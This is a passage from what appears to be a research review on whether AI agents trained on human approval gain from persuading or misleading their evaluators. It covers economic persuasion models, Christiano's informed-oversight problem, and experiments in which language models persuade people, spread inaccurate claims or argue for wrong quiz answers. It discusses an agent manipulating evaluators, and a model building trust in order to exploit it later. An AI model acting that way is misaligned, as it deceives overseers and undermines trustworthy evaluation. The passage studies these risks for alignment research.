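Gentzkow and Kamenica also show that competition can reduce how much information is revealed. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20 per cent chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the chance is above 50 per cent. Each company can reveal which patients its own drug suits, or reveal nothing. If both reveal nothing, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If only one reveals, it sells to 20 per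 cent and its rival sells to 40 per cent. If both reveal, each sells to 34 per cent. Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies had been maximising their joint sales, they would have revealed everything.

If each company could also publish tests of its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. So an opponent helps most reliably when it can expose flaws in the other side's case as well as present its own. Ordinary feedback training looks more like the market where companies publish tests only of their own drugs, since raters compare two answers that don't criticise each other.

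Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study senders whose interests are exactly opposed, so that one gains only what the other loses. They find that most such preferences lead to full revelation when each sender runs experiments independently of the other. The two drug companies don't fit this case, because they can increase their combined sales.

These results on competition all assume that the senders can't misreport their evidence. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, drops this assumption. Two senders know the truth and want opposite decisions, and each can lie but loses more payoff the bigger the lie. Vaccari finds that, under mild restrictions on how the receiver interprets the reports, each sender sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. When the reports conflict, the receiver knows that at least one sender is lying but can't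 always tell what the truth is, and persuasion sometimes succeeds. He also finds that if one sender loses more by lying, the other reveals more. By the same logic, an agent that learned to lie with less loss would lead its opponent to reveal less too.

More senders can even leave the receiver worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when disclosing verifiable evidence is costly, because each sender discloses less when it expects the others to disclose more. The receiver's attention may also be limited. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no sender can drown out another's evidence with useless messages, but a fast agent facing a human evaluator could easily do so.

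### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed a related problem about agents trained on an overseer's approval. The overseer can reward good behaviour reliably only if it can find out what the agent knows about its own output. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states a sufficient condition. Let $U(y)$ be the true value of an output $y$, and let $B(y)$ be the overseer's estimate, which the agent receives as its reward. If $B$ is an efficient estimate relative to the agent, meaning that the agent can't predict how it will be wrong, then

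$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[B(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[U(y)] \quad \text{for every output } y$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}$ is the expected value given everything the agent knows. The agent then maximises its reward by maximising true value.

This condition can fail even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. Suppose the overseer wants original pictures but can't tell them from copies. The agent knows which picture it copied, while the overseer might have to search every existing picture to find the source. The agent's advantage here comes from its knowledge of this particular output, which may have little to do with how capable the two are in general. The condition may also fail when the overseer sees everything the agent sees. An overseer could read the same network traffic as an agent defending a computer system and still not understand which part is an attack.

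Scepticism doesn't solve this problem, because a sceptical evaluator can avoid over-rewarding wrong answers and still give the agent no incentive to be right. Suppose an original picture is worth 10, a copy is worth nothing, and the overseer knows that half the pictures are copies but can't tell which. A rational overseer would value each picture at 5, which is right on average. But the agent then gets a reward of 5 whether it copies or not, so it has no reason to be original. In the approval formula, the overseer's discrimination is zero. If copying is easier, training may well produce more copies, and an overseer who noticed would lower the reward for every picture, including the originals.

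### From knowing more to gaining more

Knowing more than its evaluator does not by itself mean that an agent gains more from manipulation. That conclusion requires further premises, and each of the theories drops at least one of them.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the evaluator allows for the agent's incentives. If it does so correctly, the standard of proof and the agent's accuracy limit the agent's payoff from persuasion, however skilled the agent is. A more skilled agent may get closer to that limit, as a prosecutor with better control over the evidence would, but it can't exceed it.

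The argument that a wider capability gap makes persuasion pay more assumes that the agent can make false claims that look like true ones. Milgrom and Roberts instead assume that evidence is verifiable, so the agent can withhold information but cannot lie. Even if the agent knows far more than the evaluator, a sceptical evaluator can then get it to disclose what it knows by treating silence as bad news. The argument also assumes that nobody else has both the knowledge and the motive to expose the agent, an assumption that Milgrom and Roberts drop in their results on competition.

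In the model by Kartik and colleagues, only some receivers again fail to allow for the sender's incentives. The analyst always knows the exact truth, so the payoff depends on whether some investors are credulous and how far the analyst can exaggerate, rather than on the analyst's lead in knowledge. Christiano's problem starts from the agent's superior knowledge, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that the reward may not favour good work. Manipulation earns more reward only if the agent's extra knowledge also helps it find outputs that the evaluator overrates.

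None of these models gradually increases the sender's skill while holding the receiver's fixed, so none directly predicts how the payoff changes as the gap widens. The premise about incentives seems the most likely to hold in practice. An evaluator has to know how often an agent is wrong and how good its wrong answers look to discount correctly, and both change with each new agent.

### Predictions that experiments can check

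If scepticism caps the payoff from persuasion, evaluators who approve an answer only when they are at least 90 per cent sure should be wrong in no more than about a tenth of their approvals, however capable the agent is. An experimenter could ask evaluators how confident they are and compare that with how often they are right. If they became more overconfident as the agent got stronger, that would be direct evidence that they were failing to adjust for its capability.

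Credulity should raise the false acceptance rate. Evaluators who don't know that the agent benefits from their approval should accept more wrong answers than evaluators who know, and a fixed automated evaluator should accept more than one that its developers keep updating. An experimenter would also need to measure how many correct answers each group approves, since a warning about the agent's incentive could lower false acceptance without improving people's judgement if it made them reject all answers more often.

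A capable opponent should lower the agent's payoff from persuasion. Researchers can test this by comparing judges who hear one advocate with judges who hear two. The opponent should help most when it knows what is wrong with the agent's answer and can point to evidence the judge can check. It should help less if only the agent improves. If both improve together, the models with verifiable evidence imply that the judge will usually still learn the truth, while Vaccari's model implies that some persuasion will succeed even against an opponent who knows everything the agent knows.

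## How persuasion of people grows with model size

Experiments on political persuasion come close to measuring how much a sender gains by becoming more skilled while the receiver stays the same, which the economic models do not specify. Researchers ask many language models to argue for the same policies, show the arguments to members of the public, and record how much their opinions change.

### One message from each of 24 models

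In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024. Twenty-two were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained all 22 on the same 10,000 instruction-following examples so that differences in later training would not affect the comparison. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models at the time. Their developers had not published the models' sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

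The models wrote 720 messages of about 200 words, three per model on each of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college or privatising more of veterans' healthcare. Participants read one message or none, then rated their agreement with the position on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the average rating among people who read a message minus the average among those who read none.

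A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. The effect rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, $N$:

$$\text{effect}(N_1) - \text{effect}(N_0) = 1.26 \,\ln\frac{N_1}{N_0}$$

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.65 to 1.87. At the central estimate, doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points and multiplying it by ten adds 2.9. The slope also differed between issues. On affirmative action, the messages had little effect and larger models did little better, while on veterans' healthcare both the effect and the gain from size were much larger.

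### What diminishing returns means

On this curve, a model with 70 billion parameters is 2.9 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion, and going from 70 billion to 700 billion adds another 2.9 points. The first step takes 63 billion extra parameters and the second takes 630 billion, so the gain per extra billion falls from 0.046 points to 0.0046.

Returns diminish with each added parameter, but each tenfold increase in model size adds as much persuasiveness as the last. If developers made their models ten times larger every few years, persuasiveness would rise by the same amount each time. A logarithmic curve has no upper limit and the attitude scale ends at 100, so the curve must stop fitting the data at some point, though its shape doesn't show where.

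Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 12 points for a single message. That number was already in their preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), which fitted only logarithmic and closely related curves. A logarithmic curve has no maximum, so they presumably based the estimate on the level the best models had reached and on reasons to expect little further progress.

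The journal version adds some evidence that the curve itself flattens. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the experimenters fitted several other curves, and the best fit was a log-logistic curve, which approaches a maximum. Extending this curve to 3 trillion parameters, ten times the assumed size of the largest models, adds less than 1 point to the effect. Extending it to 30 trillion adds 1.25 points.

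The evidence for the log-logistic curve, which flattens, over the other two is moderate. To compare the curves, the experimenters left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the rest. The average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for a logarithmic curve and 1.51 for a power law. The last two have no maximum, and the power law implied that larger future models might gain as much as 5 points. The three curves therefore fit the existing models about equally well but give different predictions for untested ones. The log-logistic curve does better if GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggested.

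### Coherent messages

The main reason to expect little further progress comes from an analysis of why the larger models did better. The experimenters scored each message out of 3, with one point each for readable English, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. GPT-4 did most of the scoring, after they checked that it agreed with human scorers 96 per cent of the time. Models that averaged 2 points or less persuaded nobody, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. None of the other features they measured predicted which models were persuasive, including message length, reading difficulty, and moral or emotional language.

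After adjustment for this score, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Suppose that any coherent message moves opinion by 8 points and an incoherent one has no effect. A small model that writes coherently half the time then moves opinion by 4 points on average, and a large model that always writes coherently moves it by 8. The large model is more persuasive on average, even though its coherent messages are no more persuasive than the small model's. The two commercial models already scored the full 3 points, so a still larger model could not become more persuasive by improving its score.

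The experimenters say that this explanation is tentative. They did not assign coherence at random, so it may accompany some other quality that makes large models persuasive. A competent schoolchild's essay could also earn the maximum score of 3, so the score does not distinguish an adequate argument from a brilliant one. But there was little difference in persuasiveness among the better models to explain. Qwen1.5-7B, with about 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus.

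If the explanation is right, much of the measured gain comes from the bottom of the size range, where models were still learning to write a usable argument. Agents whose work people can barely check passed that stage long ago, so the steep part of the curve is weak evidence of how widening the gap further would affect them.

The ceiling also applies only to the kind of persuasion tested. The models wrote one short message, had no information about the reader and were not trained to persuade. The experimenters say that a model trained to persuade might exceed 12 points.

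### Conversations with 19 models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the previous study, removed those restrictions. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

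Conversation was more persuasive than a single message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9. For GPT-4.5, the effects were 6.9 and about 10.5 points. A model can therefore persuade people more than the limit for a single message would suggest.

The experimenters measured scale by the amount of computation used in a model's initial training, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Llama 3 8B, for instance, used more than twice as much computation as the larger Qwen1.5-14B because it was trained on nearly four times as much text. So the gain per tenfold increase in computation is not directly comparable with the 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

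The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Added points | Statistically distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation, all models | 1.59 | Yes |
| Ten times the computation, models with identical later training | 1.83 | Yes |
| Ten times the computation, models tuned by their developers | 0.32 | No |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | Yes |
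| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 | Yes |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, developer-tuned models | 0.63 | Yes |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 | No |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | Yes |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 | Yes |

The estimate of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation has an interval from 1.07 to 2.13. Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of the leading models of the time at 10.6 points, so ten times more computation would raise it to about 12.2 and a hundred times more to about 13.8. The curve is again logarithmic, so the gains continue, but each further point takes more computation than the last. If a model takes one unit of computation to train, going to ten units adds about 0.18 points per extra unit, and going from ten to a hundred adds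 about 0.018.

The result for developer-tuned models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, is harder to interpret. Companies had already trained these models extensively for general use by methods they do not publish. The interval for their trend runs from −1.18 to 1.85, so larger models could be less persuasive, no more persuasive, or more persuasive by as much as the trend among the identically trained models. A direct comparison does suggest that the trend is weaker among developer-tuned models, by 1.39 points, though the interval for that difference (0.11 to 2.72) almost reaches zero. Because there were only a handful of these models, and the sizes of several are outside estimates, the result is best read as a failure to detect a trend.

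The two versions of GPT-4o show why persuasiveness varies so much within the group. OpenAI released one in August 2024 and the other in March 2025. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. The experimenters treat the two as equal in scale and attribute the difference to later training. On the overall curve, a gain of that size through scale alone would take about 160 times as much computation. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both of which probably took several times as much computation to train.

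So an agent can become considerably more persuasive without becoming larger. OpenAI did not publish what it changed, and nothing indicates that it was aiming for political persuasion. Ordinary training for general use seems able to change persuasiveness more than a generation of scaling does, perhaps as a side effect.

### Training a model to persuade

To test the effect of training for persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the participant's mind, instead of how highly a rater would score it, as in feedback training. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

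Using a reward model to choose among candidate replies raised the persuasive effect of two open models by 2.32 points from a base of 7.3. Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9 and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Developer-tuned models gained only 0.63 points. The experimenters suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from.

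The procedure is the part of the study closest to training an agent for approval, because it selects the reply that most changes the listener's mind. It is fairly mild, since it does not alter the persuading model and can only pick from replies the model would have produced anyway. Reinforcement learning could probably go further, because it would shift the model towards such replies over many rounds.

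Imitation worked less well. Training the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. A smaller experiment by Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the reverse. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages and tested its written arguments on 835 Americans. They trained it first on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively, then on persuasive arguments to imitate, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed more minds than the other.

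Imitation increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage alone, and training on the pairs added a negligible 0.03. The disagreement may be partly due to the models' starting points. A model just trained on conspiracy websites probably argues badly about whether to keep the penny in circulation, so it had much to gain from examples of decent arguments. The open models in the larger study could already hold a normal conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues also found GPT-4 no more persuasive than a neutral text. This conflicts with the larger experiments and suggests that the smaller study's set-up, with about 167 people per group, could not reliably detect moderate effects.

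Both studies found that training can change how persuasive a small model is without changing its size, but their results differ on which kind of training works.

### More claims and less accuracy

*The Levers* tested eight instructions for making models persuasive, and the most effective was to supply facts and evidence. It produced an average effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories helped the models less, and appealing to the listener's moral values made them less persuasive than the plain instruction did. To find out why facts worked, the experimenters counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 per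 cent among developer-tuned models.

They had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points. Imitation training, which did not make them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9 points.

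Size was an exception, because among models with identical later training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from training or instructing a model to persuade, not from capability itself. Developer-tuned models don't fully fit this pattern. In one experiment, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, a much smaller model released over two years earlier.

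The models' false claims seem to have been a by-product of their attempts to persuade, not the reason people were persuaded. When the experimenters told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it made more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. For a given total number of claims, conversations with more false ones were not more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the experimenters work, suggests that a model trying to make more and more claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material.

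Even if false claims are only a by-product of persuasion, they can be a problem in an agent trained on approval. If they persuade about as well as true claims and take less work to produce, a reward for persuasion gives the agent no reason to leave them out. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The model would make about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition.

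### Newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) is the largest later comparison of commercial models. It covers seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, in two experiments with 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. The models argued about a $15 minimum wage and about lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The main outcome was the share of people on the model's side afterwards, rather than their average rating, so the figures are not comparable with those of the earlier studies.

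In the first experiment, the models increased support for the lower fees by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign video. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, with an older Claude model, found no significant difference between the model and campaign advertising. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The standard errors are between 3 and 5 points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain, although Claude came first and Grok last or close to it on both issues in both experiments.

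Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their study cannot establish the cause, because it ranks products that differ in many ways and does not relate the ranking to size or to any measure of capability. Comparing the two experiments does not establish it either. On the minimum wage, GPT-5 did better in November (14.5 points) than GPT-4.1 had in August (11.7), but Gemini 3 did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Grok 4 was tested both times, and its effect fell from 12.7 points to 10.7. In August every model had argued against raising the minimum wage, while in November each argued against whatever the participant already believed. A change in design can evidently shift the result about as much as a new generation of models.

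The researchers also reused, word for word, the instruction in *The Levers* that tells a model to supply facts, and found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Urging participants to take some action, such as signing a petition, predicted how far they moved, though the researchers did not assign this at random. A conversation's reliance on named sources and numbers did not predict movement. So making more claims does not reliably increase persuasion for every model on every issue.

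*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) again found that claims mattered. In its experiments, models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 beat skilled human persuaders. Across the first two studies, the models moved British participants by 13.9 points on the 100-point scale, compared with an average of 10.6 points for the instruction to use facts in *The Levers*. Some of the difference is probably due to the topics, because the new study covered only ten issues, which expert debaters had picked as the easiest to argue. The new figure is still below the 15.9 points estimated for the most persuasive combination of 2025 methods.

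The same experiment isolated one part of the capability gap, the speed and volume of the models' writing. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. In one condition, the experimenters held them to the human debaters' pace of about 55 words per reply, with a delay of about 92 seconds. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 30 per cent. The limits did not change the models' knowledge or reasoning ability, so a sizeable part of their persuasiveness came from speed and volume. Both may keep increasing after a model's arguments have stopped improving.

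Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decay matters a great deal for politics, where persuasion also tends to be weaker outside the laboratory, but much less for a myopic agent, whose reward depends on what the evaluator thinks when the episode ends.

Pooling older studies has not clarified the trend. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant differences in persuasiveness among three groups of models (GPT-3 and 3.5, the GPT-4 family, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7). With only three to five studies in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

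### Attitude change and approval

All of these experiments measure attitudes on contested questions, whereas an evaluator in feedback training gives a verdict on an answer that may be wrong. Nobody can say whether a participant whose support for abolishing the electoral college rose by ten points made a mistake, so the experiments can't measure a false acceptance rate. They also can't separate manipulation from honest explanation, since a person who learns a relevant fact ought to change their mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes the related criticism that such experiments don't track how often models use manipulative techniques or whether those techniques cause the changes in belief.

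The same shift in attitude can also produce different numbers of approvals. Suppose 100 evaluators rate their confidence in a wrong answer from 0 to 100 and approve it if they are above 50. A persuasive explanation adds 10 points to everyone's confidence. If they all started at 30, it gains no approvals. If they all started at 45, it gains 100. If their starting points were spread evenly over the scale, it gains about 10. A persuasive effect that has levelled off in points could therefore still produce many more approvals on tasks where evaluators are close to undecided, and hardly any where they are confident that the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues use an outcome that is closer to approval in this respect, because it counts the people who end up on one side of a threshold.

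Survey participants may also be easier to persuade than evaluators, because they were giving opinions and nothing depended on their being right. An evaluator is supposed to look for errors and may have a source document or test results. But political opinions may be harder to change than an evaluator's view of an answer they have never seen before, so it is uncertain which group is easier to persuade.

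These experiments also can't show persuasion's share of the gains in approval, because the models earned nothing for being right.

The studies widen the capability gap only by using larger or better-trained persuaders, while drawing participants from the same general population. Those participants meet one model, once or a few times, so they have no chance to learn how good its arguments are and discount them. The curves therefore can't show what would happen if evaluators also became more capable, or if they knew how persuasive the new agent was.

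One study suggests that model size may affect persuasion quite differently when the audience is a language model. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) paired larger and smaller models from the same families and measured how far one changed the other's judgement. Larger models were more persuasive overall, but that systematic advantage disappeared among pairs of different models. In two of the three families, the smaller models were at least as influential as the larger ones.

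## What the listener knows and whether the claim is true

A language model can out-argue a person because it knows more, reasons better or writes faster. Comparing models with expert human persuaders helps separate these advantages, since experts also know their subject and argue well but cannot write as fast. Hackenburg and colleagues made this comparison in experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners, and the models beat the skilled people.

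### Models against experts

In the three studies of political attitudes, a typical text conversation lasted 14 minutes, and listeners did not know whether their partner was a model or a person. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders shifted attitudes on the 100-point scale, relative to a chat about a neutral topic, and how much more the models shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Effect in points | Models' lead in points |
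|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They spent about eight paid hours researching the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of the 56 debaters, 43 returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They used software that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the model would have written instead. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The model's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters comes from an analysis that puts its lead over the uncoached debaters at 6.0 points,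 so the last two rows of the table are not strictly comparable.

The models' advantage also extended to donations in a fourth study, where listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional canvasser.

### The part played by time

Limiting the models to the coached debaters' message length and writing speed reduced the models' lead over them from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6). So in this contest, the time part of the capability gap accounts for all of the models' measurable lead over experts.

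The models' knowledge may still have mattered. Being able to produce facts on any subject helps a persuader more when there is room to state them, so knowledge and speed probably work together. The experimenters also limited message length and reply speed at the same time, so the result can't show which limit mattered more. Even under both limits, the models were about as persuasive as coached champions, who had twice the effect of an ordinary online worker.

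Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' lead mainly to the number of factual claims they make in a conversation. Across 13 experimental conditions, this number accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The explanation fits the coached debaters less well. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 per cent increase, so they must have made about four or five. The constrained models made about 12 but were no more persuasive than the debaters. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better.

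A milder limit on length may make no difference. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a model try to talk Americans out of conspiracy theories they believed. Telling the model to be brief cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and its claims from 26 to 18. Belief fell by 13.8 points on a 100-point scale with the brief version and 10.9 with the full one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument reduced the effect to 3.8 points.

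To remove an agent's time advantage, an evaluator would therefore need a tight limit, which would also restrict honest explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues constrained their models, listeners' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Very short explanations may also make errors harder to spot. In an experiment by Friedman and colleagues, described in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), people caught errors in a model's reasoning most often when its explanations were of medium length.

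### Better-informed listeners

The models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed listeners and 5.4 points among better informed ones. The difference is statistically clear but modest, and because it compares leads rather than the models' total effects, it could arise even if knowledge gave listeners no protection against the models. For example, if a model moved both groups by 14 points, while human persuaders moved the less informed by 7.0 and the better informed by 8.6, the lead would still shrink from 7.0 to 5.4.

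Listeners' initial opinions made more difference than their knowledge. The lead was 8.7 points among listeners who were relatively opposed to the policy and 3.7 points among those relatively in favour, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Experimenters need questions with right answers to measure directly whether listeners accept false claims.

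### A quiz with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-option questions and paid them for correct answers. 180 people worked alone, and the rest chatted during the quiz with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or another participant, who earned money by getting the quiz taker to choose a particular answer. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

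| Persuader | Agreed when it argued for the right answer | Agreed when it argued for the wrong answer | Change in accuracy, right answer | Change in accuracy, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% | +12.2 points | −15.1 points |
| Paid human | 85% | 35% | +7.8 points | −7.8 points |

The changes in accuracy are relative to people who worked alone. Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans when arguing for both right and wrong answers, but most people still rejected its wrong answers.

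Much of the gap between how often quiz takers agreed with right and wrong answers comes from what they already knew. On their own, they got 70 per cent of the questions right. Without hearing any argument, they would therefore have agreed with 70 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, a gap of 40 points. The gap was 43 points with Claude and 50 with human persuaders.

One way to allow for prior knowledge is to compare each change in accuracy with the largest change possible. Claude achieved 41 per cent of the possible 29.8-point gain when it argued for right answers, and 22 per cent of the possible 70.2-point drop when it argued for wrong ones. The corresponding figures for human persuaders are 26 and 11 per cent. So correcting a mistaken quiz taker was about twice as easy as misleading one who would have been right, probably in part because people who are right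 tend to be surer of their answer.

These percentages are approximate. On a two-option question, agreement with the right answer should equal accuracy, but the reported accuracy (82 per cent with Claude and 78 per cent with human persuaders) is 6 or 7 points lower.

A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 used partly different questions. The model raised accuracy by 8.3 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 when arguing for wrong ones. It significantly outperformed the human persuaders from the first experiment only when arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues point out that a group already scoring 70 per cent or more has less room to improve than to get worse, which may explain some of this asymmetry.

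They also link part of Claude's success to its use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely". This explanation probably doesn't hold in general, because the models that beat the debaters used fewer such words than the human persuaders did. Claude also wrote about five times as much as its human rivals, so the quiz again does not separate skill from speed.

### Listeners who are already sure

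In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) chose questions on physics, probability and logic that people got right only about half the time. Participants answered 30 of them and rated their confidence. They then discussed five with an adviser whom the experimenters had told to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

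To measure how much being right helps a model persuade, the researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and the participant could not tell from the model's record whether it was right this time. The model persuaded the participant 81 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

That ten-point advantage grew with the listener's prior confidence, from about 1 point among people who were 50 per cent confident to about 17 points among those who were 90 per cent confident. Higher confidence mainly made people who were right harder to persuade. Across that range, the model's estimated success fell from 82 to 60 per cent against people who were right, but only from 83 to 77 per cent against people who were wrong.

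So truth had an advantage mostly because some listeners already held the right answer firmly. This is discouraging for evaluators, who often need an agent's help because they don't know the answer. Confidence is also an unreliable guide, since 45 per cent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject were more accurate at first but no better at resisting persuasion. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted somewhat better.

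Conversation gave listeners something to test, and it helped right answers much more than wrong ones. In one experiment, participants who saw only a claim that a particular answer was correct, with no argument, switched to it 25 per cent of the time when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. When a model argued for the answer, the rates were 81 per cent for right answers and 48 per cent for wrong ones.

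### Learning to distrust an adviser

An evaluator who works with the same agent repeatedly might learn how far to trust it. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues had GPT-4.5 argue for the right answer in all of a participant's first four conversations, or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. The table shows how many participants then adopted the wrong answer.

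| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn the right answers | 38% | 48% |

The model's record changed the false acceptance rate by 46 points when participants received feedback, but made no significant difference when they didn't. Without feedback, the model that had been wrong every time did slightly better. Participants in that group had resisted many of the earlier false claims but were no more suspicious later. The economic models of a sceptical evaluator assume that the evaluator knows roughly how often the agent misleads. The participants without feedback didn't work that out from five conversations, and an evaluator who never learns the right answers may not either.

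The quiz results are more hopeful. Agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or 14 points between the first question and the tenth, while agreement with its right answers did not fall significantly. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, but agreement with human persuaders did not fall for either right or wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, their later agreement with Claude dropped from 73 to 60 per cent. There was no such drop after the same experience with a human persuader, so the drop with Claude is not simply due to those quiz takers knowing more.

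The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. The quiz had twice as many conversations as the study by Jones and colleagues, and only the quiz paid people for being right. In both studies, the experimenters instructed the model to mislead people far more often than an ordinary assistant would, which gave listeners unusually strong evidence against it.

A good record did little to increase trust, because people trusted the models from the start. In their first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83 per cent of the participants who disagreed with it. After it had been right four times, it persuaded 90 per cent, though the increase could be due to chance. When participants received feedback and its record was mixed, it persuaded 55 per cent. A model that was honest for a while in order to exploit people's trust later would therefore gain little, at least with people who begin as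 trusting as these.

### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

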